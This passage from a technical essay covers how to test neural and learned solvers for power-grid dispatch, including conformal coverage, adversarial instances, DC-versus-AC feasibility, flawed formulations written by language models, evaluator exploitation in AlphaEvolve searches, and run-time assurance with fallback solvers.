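At 90%, the intervals were about two to four times narrower than the certified ones. The largest improvement, on the 1,354-bus grid, was partly due to a poorly trained network, which left more room for improvement. The certified widths on that grid varied enormously between splits, mainly because the training settings suited one split badly.

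The method assumes that the calibration instances and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution, that every plan is feasible, and that every lower bound is valid. Choosing the best of four combinations on the same data weakens the guarantee slightly. With 5,000 calibration instances and a target of 90%, the theorem guarantees about 88% coverage for the version without a minimum width, although the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

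A 90% interval cannot replace a certificate, because about one optimum in ten lies outside its interval. With one dispatch every five minutes, that would be about 10,500 optima a year. Li and colleagues propose the intervals for deciding which instances deserve more computing time. A wrong guess there wastes some effort or leaves a plan slightly worse than it could be.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) similarly aims to stop an exact solver once its answer is probably good enough, without waiting for proof that it is optimal. During the search, a neural network estimates the true gap between the current answer and the optimum, and calibration determines when the solver may stop. The answers were within 0.1% of the optimum with 95% probability. The speed-up exceeded 60% on five of six problem families but was only 8% on the sixth.

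### Ordinary and stressed cases

Average coverage of 90% can hide much lower coverage for some kinds of instance. Without the minimum width, Li and colleagues' method still covered about 90% of the test instances on the largest grid, but only about half of the 5% with the narrowest certified intervals. Coverage of 92% on the rest is enough to keep the average at 90%.

The neglected cases there were the ones on which the networks had done best, so the harm was small. The arithmetic would be the same if the neglected 5% were the hottest afternoons of the year, when an operator most needs a reliable estimate.

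Ideally, the probability would hold for each instance. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), researchers have proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. A tester can instead define groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The groups must depend on facts known before solving, such as whether total demand exceeds 95% of its record. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this to overlapping groups, such as days with high demand and days with a line out of service.

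Each group needs enough calibration data of its own. If 5% of 5,000 calibration instances are stressed, the stressed group has 250, which is enough for a 99% guarantee. If only one in 50 of those also has a major line out of service, that smaller group has five instances, which can support a guarantee of at most 83%. The guarantee for each group is still only an average over that group.

The failure-rate calculation has the same weakness. If 250 of the 5,000 tests involve stressed conditions and none of those 250 fails, the failure rate under stress could still be as high as 1.2%, twenty times the upper bound for all conditions together. A tester who cares about stressed conditions should generate several thousand stressed instances and report their results separately.

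### Searching for bad inputs

Random tests seldom hit rare failures, so some testers search for them deliberately. They start from an instance and change it step by step to make the solver's answer worse. Verifiers use similar searches to find counterexamples. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none proves very little.

In an early example, *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) attacked networks for logical formulas and travelling-salesman tours. Changing an instance normally means solving it exactly again, so the researchers made only changes whose effect on the answer they could work out without doing so. For instance, if four towns lie at the corners of a square, adding a fifth town on one of the sides doesn't change the length of the shortest tour. In a satisfiable formula,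 they could add or remove variables in any condition, as long as a known solution still satisfied that condition.

NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, was right on 89% of ordinary test formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Random changes lowered this to 86%, and the deliberate attack lowered it to 50%. On satisfiable formulas alone, changing 0.2% of the entries lowered its accuracy to below 50%. A network for tours of 20 cities had an average gap of more than 2% after the attack added five cities.

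The altered instances were valid problems, but Geisler and colleagues generated the originals at random and gave the attack full knowledge of the network. The results therefore don't measure how often a user would meet such instances, but they show that a test set from the same generator as the training data can make a network look much better than it is. Further training on attacked formulas raised the accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54%.

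*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) reports an attack from Los Alamos National Laboratory on CANOS-PF, a graph network with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. CANOS-PF predicts the voltages and power flows that result from a dispatch, but doesn't choose the dispatch itself. Parker trained it for a 14-bus grid and used a conventional optimiser to look for inputs where its predictions differed most from a solution of the AC equations.

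The attack could change the plants' power output and voltage settings, within the limits of a standard test grid, but not the loads or the lines. It found errors of up to 3.4 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage. In a second experiment, Parker searched for the smallest change to a training instance that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94 per unit, when the equations gave 0.90 or less. The search succeeded in 65 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only two or three settings. In one case, changing a single plant's voltage by 0.04 per unit was enough.

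These inputs are more plausible than randomly generated formulas because each setting is individually permitted. An operator might still never choose these combinations, and many of them put a plant's voltage close to its lower limit. The predictions at these inputs failed to balance the power at each bus by 0.3 per unit on average, compared with 0.04 on the training data. The AC equations can have several solutions, so a prediction that differs from one might match another, but these imbalances show that the predictions did not accurately match any solution.

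The optimiser searches locally, so it may miss larger errors. The average imbalance was larger, at 0.7 per unit, on an ordinary test set that included line and plant outages. The network had seen no outages in training. A tester who attacked only the plant settings would have missed this weakness.

A neural solver that falls back on an exact solver also depends on how long the exact solver takes. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) search for instances that make exact solvers slow. Their search programs need no knowledge of the solver, because they propose an instance, measure the running time and use the result to choose the next instance.

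For a scheduling problem with ten jobs and five machines, the hardest instance found took IBM's CP Optimizer 238.6 seconds. The hardest of 100,000 random instances took 4.5 seconds, and a typical one took 0.13. A firm that had timed its fallback only on random instances could therefore miss a one-minute deadline by about three minutes. One 20-city tour problem took Concorde about 8 seconds, while the hardest of 58 standard instances with up to 300 cities took 2.2 seconds.

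The searches could set almost every number in an instance. The distances between the 20 cities, for example, did not have to fit any map, so a delivery firm may never see anything like them. Some of the hardness also depended on Concorde's random choices. One instance took 10 seconds with the choices used in the search but only 1.3 seconds with new ones, so Fravel and colleagues timed the final instances again with new choices.

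Some researchers recommend that every experimental paper report the hardest instances that a fixed-size search finds for the paper's own solver. They tested the method only on exact solvers, but it works with any quantity that a program can measure repeatedly. For a neural solver, the largest constraint violation would be a good target, because a program can measure it without knowing the optimum. Restricting the search to loads and outages from the operator's records would make the results more realistic.

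### New loads, grids and problem sizes

A solver can pass a careful test and still fail when the inputs change. On a 118-bus grid, the AC method that Liu and colleagues ranked highest under ordinary conditions had an average prediction error of 0.306%, which rose to 87.063% under heavy load and congestion. Methods that remained feasible in these conditions did so largely because a later calculation, which took extra time, enforced the constraints.

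Outages are harder to handle than new loads. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) explains that an outage changes the rule the network learned, even if the loads follow the same pattern. A tester therefore cannot correct for an outage by giving more weight to certain load patterns in the old data, and needs instances solved with the line removed.

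Outages harm the answers of some networks more than others. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested a graph network on outages that were absent from its training data. The network's optimality gaps were comparable to the 3% to 4% typical of DC approximations, but its constraint violations grew.

Testing a network on a larger grid than it was trained on is more demanding. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Training on all three small grids together was about as good as training on the 118-bus grid alone, and both were worse than training on the 500-bus grid. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced the error of one network, CANOS-PF,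 by up to 54.6%. Adding random outages gave mixed results. A supplier's tests on small grids are therefore weak evidence of how well a network will perform on a large one.

Some routing solvers cope better with changes in the maps. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trained networks only on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities. On maps of 1,000 cities, the larger networks had gaps below 1.3% for three of four city layouts. Clustered maps were the hardest. The final version of the language-model solver by Jiang and colleagues did only slightly worse even on clustered maps. Its average gap rose from 1.07% to 1.41% for tours and from 4.53% to 5.12% for deliveries with limited vehicle capacity, and all its answers were feasible. Both tests used artificial maps, so a delivery firm would still need to test either solver on its own past orders, including those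 from its busiest days.

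## Checking that the mathematical problem matches the real one

Suppose someone writes demand in the two-plant problem as "at most 100 MW" instead of "exactly 100 MW". Running neither plant then satisfies every stated constraint and costs nothing. Any other plan would cost more, because generating electricity costs money, so running neither is provably optimal. An exact solver would report this plan as optimal and a formally verified checker would accept the proof, but the town would have no electricity.

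Constraint checks and certificates compare an answer with a formulation, so they can't reveal that the formulation is wrong. It may simplify the physics too much, contain wrong or outdated data, leave out a necessary constraint, or have an objective that omits something people care about. Finding such errors takes information from outside the formulation, such as a more detailed simulation, fresh measurements, or the judgement of someone who knows the job.

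### Why DC plans break the AC equations

The linear DC model of the grid is an example of simplified physics. It assumes that lines have little resistance, voltage is at its nominal value everywhere, and the phase angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. It also leaves out reactive power. These simplifications make the equations linear and quick to solve.

Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proved that no dispatch from the standard DC-OPF satisfies the full AC equations. In the DC model, the power entering a line at one end equals the power leaving it at the other, so total generation equals total demand. Real lines lose some power as heat, so in the AC equations total generation must exceed total demand, which it never does in a DC-OPF dispatch.

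The proof makes four assumptions, all of them ordinary:

- Each load draws a fixed amount of active and reactive power.
- At least one line carries power.
- The matrix that describes the lines is symmetric.
- Every line has positive resistance and reactance.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the mismatch. Baker found that it grew with the load in 5,000 random cases on a 14-bus grid.

For a worked example, suppose both plants feed the town through one line. In the DC model, the line carries 10δ units of power, where δ is the difference in phase angle in radians and one unit is 100 MW. A plan of 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B therefore needs δ = 0.1. If the line has a conductance of 1 unit and both voltages are nominal, the AC equations give

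power sent = 10 sin δ + (1 − cos δ)

power received = 10 sin δ − (1 − cos δ).

At δ = 0.1, the plants send 100.3 MW and the town receives 99.3 MW. To deliver 100 MW, δ must rise to about 0.1007 and the plants must produce about 101 MW. If B supplies the extra megawatt, the plan costs 3,250, or 1.6% more than the certified optimum of 3,200. If A supplies it, A exceeds its limit by 1 MW. The line also needs about 15 megavars of reactive power at the town's end to hold the voltage there, and the DC model cannot represent reactive power.

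In practice, operators account for losses, for example by letting one plant cover them or by adding fictitious demand. Baker argues that even then, the DC voltages and angles violate the AC equations. One step of this second proof is weak because it treats all the conductances in a sum as positive. In the usual definition, they have mixed signs and add up to zero on a grid of simple lines. But the conclusion holds in the one-line example, where raising generation to 101 MW covers the losses, yet the town still receives only 99.3 MW at the DC model's angle of 0.1.

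### How operators re-check a schedule

*A Bezier Curve Based Approach to the Convexification of the AC Optimal* (2025) describes the usual test of a plan. The tester fixes the plants' planned outputs and voltages, solves the AC power-flow equations, and measures the corrections the plan needs. One plant, at a location called the *slack bus*, makes up the difference between generation and demand.

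*A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) tested several kinds of DC plan this way. Plans from the plain DC model caused the largest violations. The slack plant had to cover all the losses, which often pushed it past its limit, and the lines next to it tended to overload. According to the paper, when the calculation finds no workable state, operators override some of the market's decisions by hand, which typically raises costs.

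California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, has automated much of this work. Two of its documents from 2009, California ISO's *Proposed Solution to Mitigate Concerns Regarding AC Power Flow under Convergence Bidding* (2009) and California ISO's *Market Optimization Details* (2009), describe a loop:

1. An optimiser chooses a schedule under the linear line limits identified so far.
2. A second program runs an AC power flow on that schedule and looks for overloaded lines.
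3. It turns each overload into a new linear constraint and recalculates how losses depend on the output at each location.
4. The optimiser runs again, until no overloads remain or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

In the example, the first round would give 60 MW and 40 MW. The AC calculation would then find a loss of about 1 MW, and the next round would give 60 MW and 41 MW.

This loop can end without a successful check in two ways. It can reach the maximum number of rounds with overloads remaining, or the AC calculation can fail to converge. In the second case, the 2009 software automatically switched to a DC power flow, the approximation that the check was supposed to test, and used the DC equations in all later rounds.

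California ISO studied the problem by increasing the load at one location. When engineers made the program retry the AC equations in every round, the equations converged in the second round in many cases, because the DC run had already identified the overloaded line. With still more load, the voltage at that location fell to a tenth of its nominal value and the AC calculation kept failing. The calculation recovered once the engineers enforced more line limits nearby or capped the net power at that location. The software may have changed, but anyone who relies on a similar loop should record which equations the last round used.

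### What the adjustment costs

Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest adjustment that makes an approximate plan satisfy the AC equations. Finding the exact smallest set of plants whose outputs must change is too hard for large grids, because it combines on/off choices with nonlinear physics. They instead ranked the plants by solving a simpler problem that penalises changes in output. They then let the outputs of more and more of the top-ranked plants change, kept the others fixed, and stopped at the first set that served all demand.

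The table gives averages over a standard collection of test grids. The extra cost is relative to AC-OPF solved to a tight tolerance.

| Starting plan | Share of capacity in plants that may change | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DC-OPF | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation of AC-OPF | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation of AC-OPF | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC-OPF, loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

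The 15.6% is the total capacity of the plants involved, and some of them may change their output only slightly. On a French grid with 6,515 buses, the DC plan needed 152 adjustable plants and cost 1.95% more after the adjustment.

These numbers could be too low or too high for real operations. Johnson and Shin let reactive power and voltages change freely, which makes the repair easier than it may be in a control room. But their ranking is a heuristic, so a smaller set of plants might be enough, and an operator who moved more plants than necessary could reduce the cost. They did not test neural solvers.

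The average of 1.10% is about as large as the 1% and 2% tolerances in the hybrid solver's tests. That solver bounded the gap only for a linear dispatch model, so tightening the tolerance to 0.5% would not reduce the cost of the physics that the model leaves out.

A more accurate formulation helps. *Improving Operational Feasibility in Large-Scale Power System Planning* (2026) found that every initial plan it tested needed changes to the plants' outputs, but including transmission losses helped most. It recommends a DC model with losses as the default. Another option is to solve AC-OPF directly. Johnson and Shin cite a solution time of about 16 seconds on a graphics processor for a grid with 78,484 buses. Such solvers look for a plan that no small change can improve, so they don't prove that no cheaper plan exists. Adding on/off decisions also makes the problem much harder.

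### A network that corrects the DC model

A neural network can also adjust the DC model and leave the optimisation to an exact solver. *Differentiable Optimization for Deep Learning-Enhanced DC Approximation of AC Optimal Power Flow* (Rosemberg and Klamkin, 2025) describes one version, called DC2AC. The network takes the demand at each location as input and predicts two sets of numbers for the DC model. One set acts like extra demand and can represent losses. The other changes how strongly each line responds to a difference in phase angle. A linear solver then finds the optimal plan for the adjusted model, and the network is trained to bring these plans close to AC-OPF solutions.

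The experiment used 10,000 generated cases on an 89-bus grid, with 80% for training and the rest for measuring errors. The table shows the average distance from the AC-OPF solution in per unit, with errors summed over the whole grid.

| Method | Plant outputs | Line flows | Phase angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DC-OPF | 0.90 | 9.72 | 1.12 |
| Network that predicts the AC solution directly | 0.74 | 12.83 | 0.95 |
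| DC2AC | 0.22 | 7.57 | 1.08 |

If one unit is 100 MW, DC2AC reduced the total error in plant outputs from 90 MW to 22 MW. The line flows improved much less and the angles hardly at all, which Rosemberg and Klamkin attribute to the missing reactive power. All three methods did badly at high load, where DC2AC was typically only slightly better than ordinary DC-OPF. In cases with a total demand of at most 50 units, DC2AC's error in plant outputs was only 0.05.

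These are distances from the AC optimum. Rosemberg and Klamkin do not report how often the plans satisfied the AC equations, so each plan would still need the AC test. A dual solution from the linear solver would prove only that the plan is optimal for the adjusted model.

### Data, missing constraints and the objective

Suppose a fault cuts plant A's capacity to 50 MW, but the data file still gives 60 MW. The certified plan then schedules A to produce 10 MW more than it can. A constraint check that reads the same file will pass the plan, so someone has to compare the file with measurements.

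California ISO's *BPM for Managing Full Network Model* (2024), a manual for the grid model behind its markets, describes several safeguards. The physical part of the market model comes from the model that operators use to monitor the grid, so the two stay consistent. The real-time market also uses results from a *state estimator*, a program that estimates the grid's current condition from measurements. The day-ahead market does not use them, but each day staff review power-flow calculations for the next three days, partly to validate the model after planned or forced outages.

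A smaller user can timestamp every input and reject old ones. Comparing a plan's predicted flows with later meter readings also helps, because a persistent difference suggests that an input or the modelled physics is wrong.

Some constraints are left out of the mathematical problem on purpose. California ISO does not enforce limits in its market for parts of the grid that it measures too poorly, because enforcing them would produce prices and dispatches that do not reflect realistic flows. Operators have to manage those parts themselves. A program should therefore check each solution against every known limit, including those left out of the problem, and list the violations.

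Checking an answer against the formulation cannot reveal that it breaks a constraint nobody wrote down. To look for such constraints, a firm can test the formulation on old plans that its staff refused to carry out. If the formulation accepts one of these plans, the reason for the refusal may be a missing constraint.

An objective can also be incomplete. In 2009, California ISO described a day-ahead objective that added up the costs of starting plants, keeping them running at minimum load, producing energy and holding reserves. Its grid model included reactive power, but the optimisation did not price it.

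Showing staff several plans that cost nearly the same can reveal such omissions. In the two-plant problem, every plan with A between 57.9 and 60 MW costs within 2% of the optimum. If staff keep choosing 58 MW because they want spare capacity at A, the objective lacks a value for that capacity.

### When a language model writes the formulation

A language model can introduce any of these errors when it turns a description into code. In a typical pipeline, it picks out the data, decisions, objective and constraints, writes them as formulas, and translates the formulas into code for an exact solver. It may reverse an inequality, treat megawatts as kilowatts, or allow a plant to be half on. It can also turn correct formulas into wrong code, for instance by writing a loop that skips the last plant.

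Many pipelines send error messages back to the model to help it correct its code. This works when the program crashes or the solver reports that no solution exists, but a formulation that is too loose usually produces no error message. If the code omits A's limit, the solver returns 100 MW from A at a cost of 2,000 and reports "optimal".

Code can therefore run without errors but solve the wrong problem. In the DeepSeek-V3.2 test mentioned at the start, the model's code usually produced a feasible solution but almost never represented the problem correctly.

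Tests of how well models formulate problems often compare the solver's objective value with a stored answer. The stored answer also comes from someone's formulation, which can be wrong. Suppose a delivery job needs 2.5 trucks' worth of space and each truck costs 100. The correct answer is 300 for three trucks, but if the person who prepared the test allowed fractions of a truck, the stored answer is 250. The test then rejects a correct formulation and accepts one that repeats the mistake. If 10 of 100 stored answers are wrong in this way, a model that formulates every problem correctly scores 90 out of 100.

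Anyone choosing a model by its score should therefore work through some of the test problems by hand, ideally starting with those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk in their test on consulting projects by checking answers against the clients' original requirements.

### Equal costs and equivalent formulations

A formulation can be wrong even if its objective value matches a correct stored answer. For example, if someone leaves out plant B's limit of 100 MW, the optimum at a demand of 100 MW is still 3,200, because B produces only 40 MW. At a demand of 170 MW, the correct formulation has no solution, but the faulty one gives a solution in which B produces 110 MW, at a total cost of 6,700.

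The comparison can also reject a correct formulation. If one version measures cost in thousands, its optimal value is 3.2 instead of 3,200, even though both versions have the same optimal plan.

An equivalence checker compares the formulations themselves. It needs a trusted reference formulation and a rule for translating variables between the two. It tries to prove that every feasible plan in either formulation translates into a feasible plan in the other, with the same objective value or a fixed rescaling of it.

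For example, someone might simplify the two-plant problem by replacing B's output with D − a, where D is the demand and a is A's output. The new version is

minimise 50D − 30a subject to 0 ≤ a ≤ 60.

At a demand of 100 MW, the simplified version gives the right plan and cost. To test whether it is equivalent to the original for all demands between 40 and 100 MW, the checker finds the smallest value of D − a that it allows, which is −20, at D = 40 and a = 60. The simplified version therefore allows B to produce a negative amount of power, and it gives a cost of 200 when the true optimum is 800.

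If demand D always lies between 60 and 100 MW, D − a stays between 0 and 100, so B never breaks its limits and the two versions are equivalent. For linear formulations, dual solutions can prove such ranges. With on/off decisions, each test is an integer program and may take a long time to solve. Systems such as *RPX*, which certifies rewritten integer programs, still need an original formulation to compare with.

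A new problem usually has no trusted formulation to compare against. Two people, or two different language models, can write formulations independently and compare them, although both may misread the same ambiguous sentence. It also helps to test the formulation on plans that should pass and plans that should fail. The version with demand "at most 100 MW" correctly accepts 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, so the error shows up only when it also accepts a bad plan, such as running neither plant.

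### Searches that exploit a faulty evaluator

An optimiser can make a small mistake in a formulation much more harmful. If a typing error changes A's limit from 60 MW to 600 MW, the formulation still classifies most ordinary plans correctly. But a search for the lowest cost ends at a plan that takes 100 MW from A, which the correct limit would forbid.

The danger grows when one program generates candidates and another, the *evaluator*, checks and scores them to select which ones to develop further. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives a top score to one candidate in a million. A test on 1,000 random candidates would almost certainly miss the fault, but a search through ten million would find about ten such candidates and rank them first. A neural solver trained to minimise an objective function can likewise learn to exploit errors in that function.

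Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) had to guard against this in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, where they used AlphaEvolve to search for *gadgets*. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an evaluator scores the program's output. Gadgets are small structures that translate one kind of constraint into another, and better ones let the researchers prove stronger theorems about how hard some problems are even to approximate. One such problem is dividing the nodes of a graph into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups.

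The number of constraints to check grows exponentially with the size of the gadget. For the final four-group gadget, which has 19 variables, it is on the order of 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion). Checking them all was too slow for a search that had to score many candidates, so Nagda and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve rewrite the evaluator. The new version had to pass correctness tests and ran about 10,000 times faster, partly because it used branch and bound to rule out many constraints at once.

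The fast evaluator might have been correct only on the artificial gadgets in those tests. Nagda and colleagues therefore inspected its code themselves and then checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that went through every constraint. The theorems depend on that slower program, not the fast one.

This division of labour is practical because the slow check runs only on the final candidates. If the fast evaluator took one second, a check 10,000 times slower would take about 2.8 hours. The recheck catches bad gadgets that the fast evaluator accepted. It doesn't recover good gadgets that the evaluator rejected, but losing those can weaken the theorem without making it false.

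AlphaEvolve could not directly optimise the number in the final theorem, so the researchers used a substitute score to guide the search and calculated the theorem's number from the finished gadget. A poor substitute would have wasted computing time but would not have made the result wrong.

For another set of results, on the Max-Cut problem, they needed graphs that can be divided into two groups of nodes with many links between them. Finding the best division can take exponential time, so they searched for a graph and a division together. The evaluator then only had to count the links between the groups and check an easily computed property of the graph. They found graphs with as many as 163 nodes this way.

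The brute-force program can confirm only that a gadget satisfies its list of constraints, so mathematicians have to prove separately that the list is the right one for the theorem.

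## Using a neural solver in live operations

Nagda and colleagues had no deadline for checking their gadget, so their brute-force check could run for as long as it needed. A grid operator who solves a dispatch every five minutes needs a checked plan 288 times a day, including on the worst days. Klamkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the lack of strong worst-case guarantees had hindered the widespread use of optimisation proxies, despite their speed. Checking each answer removes part of that obstacle. The operator still has to decide how much control to give the network, what to use in place of a rejected answer, and when to stop using the network.

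### From offline studies to automatic action

A cautious operator extends the network's authority in stages, so that early mistakes cost little.

| Stage | Who acts on the answer | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline studies | Planners, after a slower analysis | Few failures on unseen cases, including stressed ones; better results than a simple rule | Failures lead to retraining |
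| Shadow running | Nobody; the existing solver decides | Months of live data with failures and running times within limits set beforehand | Failures that the offline tests missed |
| Advice | A person who may refuse it | Accepted plans work, and staff can explain their refusals | Unexplained refusals, or staff accepting bad plans |
| Automatic action within limits | Software, under supervision | Wider limits only after a long period without a breach or missed deadline | A breach, a rising fallback rate, or a change to the grid |

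Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch currently uses a neural network for offline studies. According to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, the network predicts the state of the grid to prescreen thousands of places where a data centre could connect. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes the developers' figure of speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. A detailed study can still reject a bad site that passed the screening, but nobody studies the sites that the network ruled out. Planners should therefore run a conventional solver on a sample of those as well.

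Offline tests can be too easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) repeated an experiment in which a network learned by trial and error to correct voltages on a small grid with five generators. As long as no lines failed, the network needed only two fixed sets of generator settings to handle every scenario, and an engineer could have programmed those without a network. When one line was out, the network succeeded in 83.8% of the tests.

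An offline study can also mislead people through false alarms. Van Hentenryck compared several networks for estimating the next day's risks. Those without a repair step for the power balance kept reporting possible imbalances when the exact solver found none, and staff would soon learn to ignore a tool that did this.

During **shadow running**, the network receives live data and has to answer on time, while the existing solver still runs the grid. This exposes missing measurements, late data and wrong units. Ninety days provide 25,920 dispatches, but results from summer are weak evidence of how the network will perform in winter.

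Shadow running doesn't test how the network handles the consequences of its own plans, because the grid follows the existing solver's plans. Suppose the network would run plant B at 40 MW and the existing solver runs it at 55 MW. The next instance starts from 55 MW, so the network doesn't have to plan from the 40 MW it chose. To test that, the operator has to simulate several hours in which each of the network's plans sets the starting point for the next.

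People may also judge a plan differently when it will be used in practice. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) compared radiotherapy plans made by an algorithm with plans made by people, for patients with prostate cancer. Physicians judged the plans without knowing which was which, first for 50 past cases and then for 50 patients who would receive the chosen plan. They found 92% of the algorithm's plans acceptable for the past cases and 86% in real treatment, but the share they preferred to the human plan fell from 83% to 61%. The algorithm was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, not a neural network, but the drop has more to do with the physicians' behaviour than with the type of algorithm.

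AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* reports that, despite the lower figure, the hospital went on to use the algorithm's plans for most of its prostate patients after integrating it step by step. The median planning time fell from 118 hours to 47.

Good average results are weak grounds for acting on a neural solver's answers automatically. Sandia National Laboratories' *Resilience Enhancements through Deep Learning Yields*, a project on networks that replace slow grid calculations, describes their reliability as unclear in high-consequence uses and calls for verification of their worst-case performance. Where that performance has not been verified, every answer needs its own check before it reaches a plant.

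### The checks around each answer

For each instance, a program outside the network can take these steps:

1. Confirm that the data are recent, that every input is within its permitted range, and that the lines and plants in service match a configuration on which the network was tested. If not, go straight to the fallback.
2. Run the network and its repair step.
3. Substitute the repaired plan into every constraint, using the operator's original data.
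4. Compare the plan's cost with a lower bound, and run an AC power flow if the plan comes from a linear model.
5. Release the plan if it passes every test. Otherwise call the fallback and check its answer too.
6. Record what happened.

The operator should fix the tolerances before the solver goes live. If staff can relax them during a busy afternoon, the acceptance rule will be weakest when the grid is under most strain. A check that crashes or runs out of time has to count as a failure.

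The log should let an engineer rerun an instance months later. It should record the inputs and their timestamps, the network version, the raw output, the repaired plan, the largest violation, the gap, the tolerances, the time taken, and any changes a person made. Many utilities seem to lack such records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

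### Run-time assurance

In *run-time assurance*, a trusted monitor watches a component that nobody can fully verify and replaces its output when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the component was a student pilot, who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without diagnosing why the pilot had stopped responding, just as a constraint check works without tracing how a network arrived at a plan.

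The arrangement is safe only if the monitor is right, the fallback is ready, and the switch comes early enough.

The monitor can catch only the hazards its designers listed, and only if its measurements are correct. Its threshold is also a compromise, which *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses for aircraft. A monitor that switches too readily makes too little use of the better controller, while one that misses dangerous situations may be efficient most of the time but still let the aircraft leave its safe range.

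The fallback doesn't have to be as good as the component it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that it be simple, verified and able to keep the system safe. For plants A and B, the rule that splits demand equally would work, although its plans cost more. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), which covers AI that runs communication networks, accepts a similar loss of performance.

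An exact solver gives cheaper plans, but it can fail or run out of time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace advance verification of a complex fallback. An operator could therefore use the exact solver as the first fallback, check its plan like any other, and use the equal split only if the exact solver also fails.

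Hobbs and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, so it breaks no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep satisfying them.

The same thing can happen in a dispatch. Suppose demand is 100 MW and a factory will add 30 MW at 18:00. Plant A can change its output almost at once but is already at its limit of 60 MW. Plant B is at 40 MW and can rise by only 3 MW a minute, so it needs ten minutes to reach the required 70 MW, while A temporarily lowers its output to make room. At 17:55 the plan of 60 and 40 still meets demand, so a monitor that tests only the current constraints would not detect the problem. But B can then reach only 55 MW by 18:00, and the town will be 15 MW short whatever the fallback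 does. The switch to the fallback has to happen by 17:50, or by 17:45 if the fallback takes five minutes to compute its plan.

Operators also need a rule for returning control to the network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback stays in control forever, and they propose a way to switch back. If operators switched back too quickly, the network's plan of 60 and 40 MW could alternate with the equal split, and each plant would have to change its output by 10 MW every five minutes. One remedy is to return control only after the network's answers have passed every check for an hour.

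Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main component. A network that fails most of its checks may cause no harm, but the fallback then runs the grid most of the time.

### When the fallback has a deadline

A fallback that works for one instance can be too slow for thousands. Suppose an operator has 300 seconds to evaluate 10,000 instances. The network and the checks take almost no time, and an exact solver needs 2 seconds per instance on each of 24 processors. If the processors share the work perfectly, the solver needs

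10,000 × fallback rate × 2 / 24 seconds.

| Fallback rate | Instances sent to the solver | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 s |
| 10% | 1,000 | 83 s |
| 36% | 3,600 | 300 s |
| 40% | 4,000 | 333 s |
| 100% | 10,000 | 833 s |

The operator hardly notices the fallback on an ordinary day with a rate of 1%, but the batch misses the deadline on a stressed day with a rate of 40%. This difference is lost in an average. If 95 days in 100 have a rate of 1% and five have a rate of 40%, the average is 2.95%, which corresponds to about 25 seconds. The five days may also be worse than the table shows, because stressed instances can take the solver longer. If each takes 3 seconds, a 40% rate takes 500 seconds, and the highest rate that meets the deadline falls from 36% to 24%.

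**Spare capacity** is the simplest remedy. Planning for the average rate would require only two processors, but handling 40% of instances takes 27 at 2 seconds per instance, or 40 at 3 seconds. If the network fails completely, handling every instance takes 67 processors at 2 seconds each. Renting the extra processors on bad days is cheaper than owning them, if they are available when other customers also need them.

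Starting the exact solver in parallel with the check helps when the check is slow. Suppose the solver takes 200 seconds for a single dispatch, an AC check of the network's plan takes 120, and the deadline is 300. If the solver starts only after the check fails, it finishes at 320 seconds, which is too late. If it starts at the same time as the check, it finishes at 200. The operator can cancel the solver whenever the network's plan passes, though running both still uses extra computation.

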